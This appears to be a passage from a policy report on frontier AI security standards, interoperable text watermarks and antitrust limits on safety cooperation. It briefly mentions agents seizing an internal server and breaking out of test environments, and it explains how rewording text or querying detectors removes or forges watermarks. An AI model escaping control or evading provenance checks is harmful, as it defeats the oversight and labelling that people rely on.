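NIST has worked more openly, but slowly. It announced AI additions to its catalogue of controls in August 2025, including a set for AI developers, and issued a preliminary draft of a broader cybersecurity profile for AI that December. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026) still called on NIST and CAISI to write voluntary security standards specifically for frontier developers, covering both theft and secret tampering. CAISI's director left in July after three months in the job, according to Lau and colleagues, and the departure is unlikely to have helped.

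ETSI, a European standards body, published a baseline standard for the security of AI systems, EN 304 223, in January 2026. It covers a system from design to retirement, but it is meant for ordinary organisations as well as frontier developers and isn't designed to reach SL5. The Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on foundational security practices in 2024. The brief is guidance, and the Forum's members don't have to pass any test of whether they follow it.

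The security rules with the widest formal support among frontier developers are probably those in the EU's code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules. Meta, which is a member, refused to sign at all. Under the chapter, each company states which attackers it intends to stop, and it may replace the listed controls with others that achieve the same aim. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that companies can follow the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Each signatory gets that benefit whatever its rivals do, which may be why so many signed.

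Developers have otherwise mostly set their own rules. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities and presents them as minimums for the whole field. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections that included limits on outgoing data. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to block unapproved outgoing connections. Three of the largest developers have thus adopted similar cheap controls without agreeing on a common standard, which suggests that such a standard wouldn't require much more of them.

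Shared tools are spreading too. Nvidia has signed the models in its catalogue since March 2025, and the Open Secure AI Alliance has pledged to build and share open security tools. The SL5 draft has attracted interest but no adopters. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

In September, six companies also signed a White House accord that includes independent external audits of their internal controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

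### Could a common standard make things worse?

A minimum standard can weaken security at careful companies if they relax once they have met it. Suppose four developers have cut their risk of theft to 0.2 per cent and a fifth is at 2 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 2.8 per cent. A standard then requires 0.5 per cent. If the four careful developers all slip back to the minimum, the chance of at least one theft is 2.5 per cent, still slightly better than before. If they stay where they are, it is 1.3 per cent. Slipping back can therefore waste most of the gain, but it has to be severe to do net harm. Publishing several levels, as RAND did, gives careful companies something to aim for above the minimum, and an expiry date forces standard-setters to raise the minimum from time to time.

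The worry about shared flaws is more serious. If every developer installs the same signing tool, a fault in it could expose all of them at once. Suppose the standard cuts each of five developers' separate yearly risk of theft from 2 to 0.5 per cent but adds a shared flaw that would let thieves into all five. The chance of at least one theft still falls unless the chance of thieves exploiting the shared flaw in a given year is above about 7.3 per cent. But the expected number of stolen models rises once that chance passes 1.5 per cent, which doesn't seem absurd for widely used software. The standard should therefore specify what a tool has to do and let companies choose different products. Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to links between buildings, where traffic has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

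Small companies have the strongest complaint. A $500,000 audit costs $100 per employee at a company with 5,000 staff and $10,000 per employee at one with 50. Secrecy adds to their disadvantage because they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this argument against the White House framework and reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan found that companies with openly available models weren't sure whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked government-approved. Large developers could face antitrust challenges if they used a standard to keep rivals out.

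Small companies should not be exempt, because a company with 50 staff and a frontier model may be the easiest place to steal one. The requirements should depend on what the model can do. A developer whose model gives a thief little that isn't already public could stop at SL2, while one with a more dangerous model would need to do more, whatever its size. Small developers can also rent computing from a cloud provider that has already passed the tests for its part of the system. Rules against theft are pointless for a model whose weights anyone can download, but signing is especially useful there because so many people pass on copies.

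## Making watermarks readable across companies

Developers can attach a signed note to the files their models produce, such as images, stating that AI made them. Any company's software can read the note, but it is easy to remove. Developers can also hide a statistical pattern in the output itself. The pattern is harder to remove, but so far a company's tools can usually detect only that company's own patterns.

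### Signed notes attached to files

The main standard for signed notes comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group. When a program creates a picture, it writes a short record of how the picture was made. It signs this record and a fingerprint of the file with a secret key, then adds a certificate identifying the key's owner. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches.

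Checking a signature doesn't require the secret key, so companies can read each other's notes without revealing anything. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) points out that camera makers and photo editors use the same standard.

The note's weakness is that it can be separated from the picture. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove it. Text pasted into an email has no file to carry a note. A valid signature can also mislead, because a camera that signs its photographs will sign a photograph of an AI-generated picture on a screen.

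### Patterns hidden in the words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to hide a pattern in text. Before the model produces each token, software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a scrambling function, which divides the model's vocabulary into a new green list and red list. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. Readers see ordinary prose, but somebody with the key can rebuild every list and count the green tokens.

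If the green list always contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, then a human text of *T* tokens should contain about γ*T* green ones. The test for a text with *G* green tokens is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce. With *T* = 200 and γ = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green tokens. If the text has 90, *z* is 40/6.12, or about 6.5. A human text would score that high less than once in a billion times.

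Raising the scores of green tokens changes what the model writes, and a strong watermark can make the text worse. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, holds a tournament among candidate words. Suppose the model has written "cold and" in a weather report. The software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities, perhaps "grey" and "overcast". The key and the preceding few words determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties settled at random. A real system draws more candidates and holds several rounds.

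The detector recomputes the scores of the words in the text. In unmarked text they average 0.5. If the two candidates are different words, at least one of them has a 1 three times out of four, so the winners average 0.75. But if both draws produce the same word, that word wins whatever its score, and the tournament doesn't raise the average. This is why the watermark is weaker in factual text and code. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

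Adding such a mark costs developers almost nothing. Google used SynthID-Text on part of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Anthropic, which uses a version of the method for Claude. Anthropic also reports a negligible effect on speed and no extra tokens. Google also has versions of SynthID for images and audio, which hide the signal in the pixels or the sound.

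### Why one company's detector cannot read another's mark

Suppose two companies use the green-list method with different keys. The first company's detector counts 90 green tokens in its own model's text and flags it. The second company's detector uses different green lists because its key is different, so it counts about 50 green tokens in the same text, gets a *z* near zero and doesn't flag it.

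The companies don't all use the same method either. OpenAI has its own system, textGrain. The French developer Mistral published another in December 2026 and described it in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID for images, but OpenAI's public checker finds marks only in content that OpenAI's tools have processed.

Companies could swap keys, but a key used to detect a hidden mark can usually also be used to add one. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simplified green-list method that uses a single green list throughout, with that list as the secret key. A rival with the list could write a racist rant that tested as the other company's output. It could also remove the mark by replacing words on the list with words not on it.

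Secrecy even makes it hard to tell whether a company watermarks its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used a published test that has a model make many similar choices and looks for preferences that would reveal a watermark. The test found watermarks on a local model whose marking Desyatirikov controlled, but it found none in ten set-ups on a Claude model that Anthropic says is marked.

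One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips marking when the same few words have already appeared. If that includes words in the user's prompt, a test that asks the model to copy words from the prompt turns off the mark in the text being tested. Desyatirikov showed this on an open model but can't tell whether Claude's software works the same way.

A redesigned test found a clear pattern in Claude Fable 5.1 and none in two Claude models that were thought to be unmarked. But Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests, and the refusals were uneven, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An unmarked open model also produced a pattern about as large as Fable's. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a pattern like Fable's, which is fairly good evidence that the test was detecting the watermark. Still, a regulator would do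 much better to demand access to the detector than to rely on tests like this.

### Four ways to make marks readable

| Remedy | What a company gives away | Resistance to forgery | Resistance to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared service that holds every key | Its key, to the service | Good, until somebody steals the keys | Fair, if the service limits repeated checks |
| Publicly readable marks | Its reading key, to everyone | Poor, if the same key also writes marks | Poor, because anyone can see which words to change |
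| A registry of detectors | The address of its detector and the rules for using it | Good, because each key stays at home | Fair, if every company limits repeated checks |
| Common metadata, such as C2PA | Nothing secret | Good, while signing keys stay secret | Poor, because a screenshot removes it |

A person who can query a watermark detector without limit can reword a text until it is no longer flagged. Someone who wants to forge the watermark can use the detector's results to learn which word choices raise the score.

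Publicly readable watermarks could resist forgery if they used separate keys for writing and reading, as C2PA does. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that work this way, but these have to fit a digital signature into the word choices, so they need long passages and a few edits can break them.

A registry is the easiest remedy to agree on because nobody has to trust a central body with a key. But a newspaper that wants to check a confidential document would have to send it to every company in the registry. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, says fact-checkers have to upload images to each provider's system separately.

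The most promising arrangement for text is probably for each company to give a sealed copy of its detector to a shared service, which would run all the copies on its own machines. The developers wouldn't receive confidential documents, and the service's staff wouldn't see the keys. But it is difficult to seal software well enough to protect a valuable key. For pictures and other files, a shared metadata format already works across companies, and a hidden mark is needed only as a backup.

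### Ten detectors produce more false alarms than one

Suppose a newsroom runs each article through ten companies' detectors, and each detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a human article is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

To keep the total error rate near 1 per cent, each of the ten detectors can be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. That limit is enough even if the errors aren't independent, because the total can't exceed the sum of the ten rates.

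Stricter detectors miss more AI text. In the green-list test, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means flagging texts with a *z* above 2.33, and a rate of 0.1 per cent raises the threshold to 3.09. For an 80 per cent chance of catching a marked text, the typical *z* has to be about 0.84 above the threshold, which is 3.17 for the looser test and 3.93 for the stricter one. Since *z* grows with the square root of the text's length, the stricter test needs a text (3.93/3.17)² ≈ 1.5 times as long, or about 310 tokens instead of 200.

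The stricter rule is usually worth using, even though it misses more marked texts. Suppose a marked model wrote 1,000 of 10,000 submissions, each 200 tokens long, and people wrote the rest. Under the looser rule, the ten detectors correctly flag about 800 marked texts and wrongly flag about 860 human ones, so more than half of the flags are false. Under the stricter rule, they correctly flag about 530 and wrongly flag about 90.

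A shared service lets one organization set the total error rate for everyone, whereas in a registry each company picks its own threshold without knowing how many other detectors a newsroom will use. The registry should therefore require every detector to report how unlikely its result would be for human text, so that users can set the threshold themselves.

Mistral's figures suggest that a rate of 0.1 per cent is achievable. At that rate, its detector found 91 to 95 per cent of watermarked 256-token passages, which Mistral presents as better than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain. But OpenAI had reported that its own method, textGrain, matched or beat every other method it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each company ranked its own method first in its own tests, so an independent comparison would be useful.

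### What happens when people edit the text

OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and about 95 per cent of 400-token ones, at a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It performed substantially worse on mathematics passages. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

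Changing a quarter of the words could remove most of the mark, probably because each word's mark also depends on the words before it. In a green-list watermark where each list depends on the previous four tokens (the setting Desyatirikov used for SynthID-Text), a token still counts towards the pattern only if it and the four before it are all unchanged. If somebody replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The 40 extra green tokens in the earlier example then fall to about 9, and *z* drops from 6.5 to 1.55, too low for even the looser rule.

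If each list depended on only one previous token, 56 per cent of the extra green tokens would survive and *z* would still be about 3.7. But common words recur so often that an outsider who collected enough output could work out the lists that follow them. Making a watermark harder to edit out therefore makes it easier to forge, and a company that expects forgers may reasonably accept one that is easier to remove by editing.

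A detector can also flag text that a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may trigger a flag even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Proofreading usually changes too few words to trigger one, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. A Spanish researcher who writes a paper and has Claude translate it gets the same flag as someone who asked Claude to write the whole paper. Newsrooms and universities should treat a flag as a sign that a model handled the text, and ask what the model did.

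### What the law requires, and who marks what

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the likely maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

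The EU published a voluntary code of practice on marking in June, separate from the code that covers security and incident reports. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply, while the rest have to prove that their own measures are good enough. The code calls for both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most content. It doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description of the metadata. Signatories also have to offer free detection, through a public specification, software or an online service.

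The code is weakest on making hidden marks readable across companies. Its interoperability duties come in stages and remain undeveloped except for signed metadata, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Garina notes that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. The code's signatories are supposed to work together in two task forces, where they could sensibly agree on a common format for querying detectors.

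By 18 November, according to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for companies that generate content. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list, though the Act still applies to them if people in the EU use their systems' output.

California's AI Transparency Act requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer a free tool for checking whether their own systems made a file. The legislature delayed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026. From January 2027, large online platforms must also look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users what they find. This requirement should help signed metadata more than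 another promise to attach it would, because a label is of little use if the websites where people see pictures ignore or delete it.

Anthropic has gone furthest with text. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes text watermarks on all current Claude models and many older ones, worldwide, and C2PA metadata on files. The watermark may fail on six older models if a customer changes certain sampling settings. Anyone can check a file's metadata, but only selected groups, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, can use the text detector.

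The Decoder reported that Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini and open-sourced the method. Publishing the method doesn't reveal the key, so outsiders can watermark their own models' text but can't detect Gemini's watermarks. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID. Meta attaches C2PA metadata to media, according to InfoQ (2026).

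OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024, and it added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. It took much longer with text.

### Why OpenAI held back its text watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had kept a working text watermark unreleased for about two years. Willison (2024) quotes the report's account of two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

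People who say they will leave often stay, but even a fraction of that loss would have cost far more than the watermark. The condition about a rival makes this an assurance problem. OpenAI publicly gave different reasons. It said that people could easily get round the mark and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing tool, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*. Both points were fair, and the example of the Spanish researcher shows that the second still is.

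The EU's law largely removed developers' fear of being the only one to mark their text, at least in Europe, because rivals have to mark theirs there too. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) announced that eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would start getting marked text by default over the following weeks. API customers anywhere could switch the mark on for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations could apply to use the detector, although OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source.

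OpenAI says it is starting in Europe to learn from real use. But a company worried about the 2023 survey would make the same choice, marking text by default only where its rivals have to do so too.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Claude's users outside the EU are therefore in almost exactly the situation the survey described, with a marked product and a large rival that doesn't mark text by default. If Anthropic disclosed whether its usage there had fallen, other developers would have better evidence than what people said in 2023.

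### Do open-weight models defeat the scheme?

SynthID-Text and similar methods add the watermark in the software that picks each word. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can run it with different software and get unmarked text. They can also use it to reword marked text from Claude or ChatGPT, and no agreement among the large developers can prevent either.

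One answer is to build the mark into a model's weights, so that the output carries it whatever software runs the model. Christ, Gunn and colleagues designed such a scheme and proved that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove the mark. Those assumptions matter a lot because people who download open models routinely train them further.

The first draft of the EU code suggested marks of this kind for open-weight models, as Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) describes. When the drafters later proposed dropping the measure, the human rights group WITNESS objected in its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026).

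Watermarking doesn't stop people who are determined to deceive, because a propagandist with a decent computer can run an open model and avoid every mark in use today. But most people use AI through an ordinary app and have no reason to remove the marks, so watermarks can still help a search engine label pages or a developer keep AI text out of its training data.

Unmarked models also limit what anyone can conclude when a detector finds nothing. Suppose an editor thinks an article is equally likely to be by a person or an AI. Suppose also that all the detectors together wrongly flag 1 per cent of human writing and catch only half of AI writing, because some of it is short, edited or produced by open models. If they find no mark, the chance that an AI wrote the article falls from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent, which is still too high to certify the article as human.

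Developers that release open models could at least ship them with watermarking switched on in the accompanying software. Anyone could switch it off, but many people who build products on these models keep the default settings, and a business that sells to Europeans has a legal reason to leave it on.

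## Staying within antitrust law

Competing developers have to talk to each other to mark text in the same way, test each other's models or pass on warnings, and antitrust law can apply when they do. Most of this cooperation is probably legal, but even a small risk of a lawsuit can deter it.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban most contracts, so American courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as unreasonable in every case, or "per se" illegal, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that they meant well or that it harmed nobody.

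Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the facts to decide whether an agreement helps competition more than it hurts it. Felstead thinks most safety collaboration could well pass this test.

Either way, Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model is outside Section 1, even if its rivals later do the same. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts can infer one from what companies say and do.

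The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases, but private plaintiffs bring most of them. If a private plaintiff wins, the court triples the damages, and each company that took part is liable for the whole sum. So even a friendly government can't promise developers that nobody will sue them.

Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 1 per cent chance each year that a sharing scheme leads to a lawsuit. Defending the case would cost $20 million, and the company would have a 5 per cent chance of losing and paying $500 million in damages, tripled to $1.5 billion. The expected cost, in millions of dollars a year, is

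0.01 × (20 + 0.05 × 1,500) = 0.95

In the earlier example of six developers, a developer gained only $200,000 by adopting the measure. The risk of a lawsuit is therefore enough to deter it, even if the lawsuit would almost certainly never be brought and would probably fail. The measure would be worth adopting only if the company's lawyers put the chance of a lawsuit at about 0.2 per cent or less. These numbers are guesses, but they show why clearer rules could matter a lot even if they didn't make anything newly legal.

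### Why safety is a weak defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition and can't consider whether competition itself is harmful, so Congress would have to address any danger that competition creates in engineering.

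Developers who defend an agreement to wait by saying that racing is dangerous are making nearly the same argument as the engineers. They have a much better argument if they tested each other's models and published the results so that customers can compare them, because companies compete harder on quality when buyers can judge it. Safety counts in antitrust law when it improves a product or informs buyers. Developers should write down these benefits when they set up a scheme, since a court may read the documents years later.

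The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them cites the engineers' case and worries that if agencies start weighing competition against safety, they will soon have to weigh competition against every other social goal.

Antitrust enforcers also have reason to be suspicious when an industry says it is cooperating for the public good. American carmakers ran a joint programme on smog control from the 1950s and let each other use the resulting patents without charge. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used the programme to ensure that none of them installed the equipment before the others. The carmakers had told California that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 models, but after the state approved devices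 from independent manufacturers, they fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

German carmakers did something similar. For five years, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the tanks and assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

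The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable: standardising the tank's filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing dosing software together. AI developers could reasonably find this reassuring, since a shared file format, a common standard and a joint testing tool are similar kinds of cooperation.

In both cases, the carmakers got into trouble for agreeing on a maximum standard. An agreement is much easier to defend if it sets a minimum and explicitly allows every member to do better or move sooner.

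### Which measures carry the most risk

Shared evaluations are probably the safest of the four measures, because testing a model doesn't limit what anyone can sell. The risk rises with unreleased models, since the tester may learn what a rival's product will do and when it will launch. Felstead warns that exchanging projected release dates or pricing plans can soften competition even if nobody agrees on anything. The companies can reduce this risk by using testers who don't work on products and by keeping dates out of the exchange. Each company should also decide alone what to do about its results, because a shared promise not to release models that fail would be a joint restriction on output.

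Sharing information about incidents is about as safe when developers stick to technical facts. The sample warning of 6 July in the section on incidents contains nothing about prices, customers or launches. Trouble is more likely when the recipients discuss what to do next. Each developer can decide for itself whether to keep using a supplier named in a warning, such as Irregular. But if the developers agree to drop the supplier together, they have organised a boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal per se.

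Standards carry more risk because they can shut out competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to stop the National Fire Protection Association from approving plastic conduit. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and won the vote by 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld its victory.

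The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could face a similar lawsuit if its tests turned out to favor its founders. It can protect itself by letting smaller developers vote, publishing the reasons for each rule and hearing appeals from developers that fail the tests.

The antitrust risk of watermarks depends on what the companies agree on. A common format that lets companies read each other's marks is like the filler neck, and few people would object to it. An agreement that everyone will mark their text is riskier. OpenAI's 2023 survey suggested that some customers prefer unmarked text, and companies that jointly refuse to sell it have stopped competing over something those customers want. The EU's marking law avoids this problem because developers can obey it without agreeing with each other on whether to mark.

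An agreement to delay models is the riskiest, because it limits output directly. Felstead goes through four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, under which developers would pause when a model turned out to have dangerous abilities:

- Each developer pauses by itself, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so this raises little concern.
- The developers sign a contract to pause whenever a member's model fails. A court could well treat this as illegal per se.
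- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails. The auditor's independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still hold up another company's product.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when a product couldn't exist without cooperation. Sports leagues are the usual example of the second reason, because teams can't play without agreeing on rules. A joint pause in AI development would be unfamiliar enough for the first reason to apply, but the second wouldn't, because companies can make AI models without a pause.

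### Ways to get legal comfort

Developers that want more certainty have several options, and most of them don't require a new law.

| Route | Speed | What it gives | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from the Justice Department or the FTC | Often months | A statement of how the agency views one specific plan | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Notified research venture | File within 90 days of signing | Rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | Needs a contract and excludes limits on sales |
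| Recognised standards body | Same filing, but the standard itself takes longer | The same protection for the body | Doesn't extend to the companies taking part |
| General guidance from the agencies | Months to write, then available to all | A statement of how the agencies judge a type of conduct | Private plaintiffs can still sue, and agencies can withdraw it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Immediate, while in force | An exemption for sharing information on cyber threats | Doesn't cover most other AI dangers |

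A company can describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter. The department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't say. Even a favourable letter gives only the department's present intention. Felstead suspects that developers haven't requested a review because the department might decline to answer, leaving them more exposed than before.

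The precedent is encouraging, though. In 2000 the department told an electricity research institute that it had no intention of challenging a plan for power companies to share information on cyberattacks, but not prices or product plans. The letters could also come quickly. In March 2020 both agencies promised to answer requests about the response to Covid-19 within seven days, and they could make the same promise for AI safety.

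Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the agencies of a joint research venture pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, and can sometimes recover their legal fees if they win. In the earlier example, paying actual rather than triple damages cuts the expected cost from $950,000 a year to $450,000. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover the exchange of technical benchmarks and jointly designed red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

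Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these routes are less promising, because formal contracts often don't suit such fast-moving work, which makes notification generally unavailable, and because letters take too long. Its authors come from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill to create a new exemption, so they have an interest in finding the present law inadequate. Their objection is right for urgent, informal exchanges, such as a phone call an engineer wants to make that night, but weaker for activities that companies can plan. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have already signed an information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic got as far as drafting a contract for testing each other's models.

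General guidance would help small developers most, because they could rely on it without paying for their own legal opinion. From 2000 the agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for collaborations they presumed lawful. One zone covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. Another covered research collaborations if at least three other independent efforts could replace the joint one. Felstead doubts that frontier developers could have used either zone.

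The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and the research institute RAND and several other organisations urged them to cover cooperation on AI security. On 17 November, the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still discussing guidance on AI safety as something the agencies might provide in future.

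Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from legitimately sharing information on cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing. An article in Just Security argues that the exemption made the law far clearer, even though it may not have changed much about what was legal.

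The 2015 Act may already cover more AI incidents than developers assume. It protects the exchange of "cyber threat indicators", which include ways of exploiting a software flaw. The warning that OpenAI could have sent on 6 July 2026, about agents taking control of an internal server, seems to fit that definition fairly well, but a warning about a model that helps with biological weapons doesn't. Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before reviving it, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it.

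Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise concludes that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Miller's work as a practising antitrust lawyer gives this opinion some weight. The Frontier Model Forum could sensibly notify its agreement as a research venture and ask the Department of Justice for a letter on three activities: cross-testing, a standard incident report and the exchange of signs that somebody is copying a model. Members would then know which of these, if any, the department objected to.

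### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill modelled on the 2015 exemption.

Section 2 lists the risks the bill covers: theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; AI that escapes oversight or control; AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers; and some kinds of unauthorised access. The bill also borrows the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones.

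Three of the four nearly free measures at least partly fit this list. Developers could test each other's models for weapons knowledge or resistance to control, but probably not for flattery or false statements. Warnings about agents that break out of a test environment would qualify, as would work on standards against theft. Watermarks would get no protection unless a developer could link them to one of the listed dangers.

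Section 3(a)(1) exempts companies that exchange information or help each other with these risks in good faith and for that "exclusive purpose". The bill defines this to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of what they do serves another purpose. This could cause difficulty for the bill's most prominent use, stopping foreign companies from copying American models by training on their outputs. Blocking the copiers would protect national security, but it would also protect a great deal of revenue for Anthropic or OpenAI. A court might treat the revenue as a by-product, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by writing "primary purpose" instead.

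Section 3(a)(2) goes much further. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but they wouldn't need approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay.

Under section 3(b), a company that receives information is exempt only if it uses the information for security and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. Under section 3(c), a company claiming the exemption must prove that it qualifies. This discourages abuse, but it also means a lawsuit could still last for some time. In the earlier example, suppose the bill cut the chance of losing from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and changed nothing else. The expected cost would fall to 0.01 × (20 + 0.01 × 1,500),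 or $350,000 a year, which still exceeds $200,000. In practice, people would also sue less often if they expected to lose, which might be the bill's most important effect.

Under section 3(d), the information-sharing exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. This list doesn't apply to the exemption for delays. The exclusive-purpose test would probably catch a price-fixing deal disguised as a delay, but extending the list to delays would be an easy improvement. The same clause preserves private lawsuits over anything the bill doesn't exempt.

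Section 3(e) keeps the notices of planned delays secret, even from freedom-of-information requests. The Justice Department needs some confidential details, but customers surely have an interest in knowing that the companies they pay have agreed to slow down. The department could publish a short summary of each notice.

Section 4 lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. A court could stop even companies that had proved their good faith, if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall.

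*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names two lead sponsors and seven co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, from both parties. Google is the only frontier developer among the listed supporters. There is no public sign that either chamber had voted on the bill by early December 2026. Unless it is enacted first, the bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

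### The slowdown dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September, seven weeks after the senators introduced their bill, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

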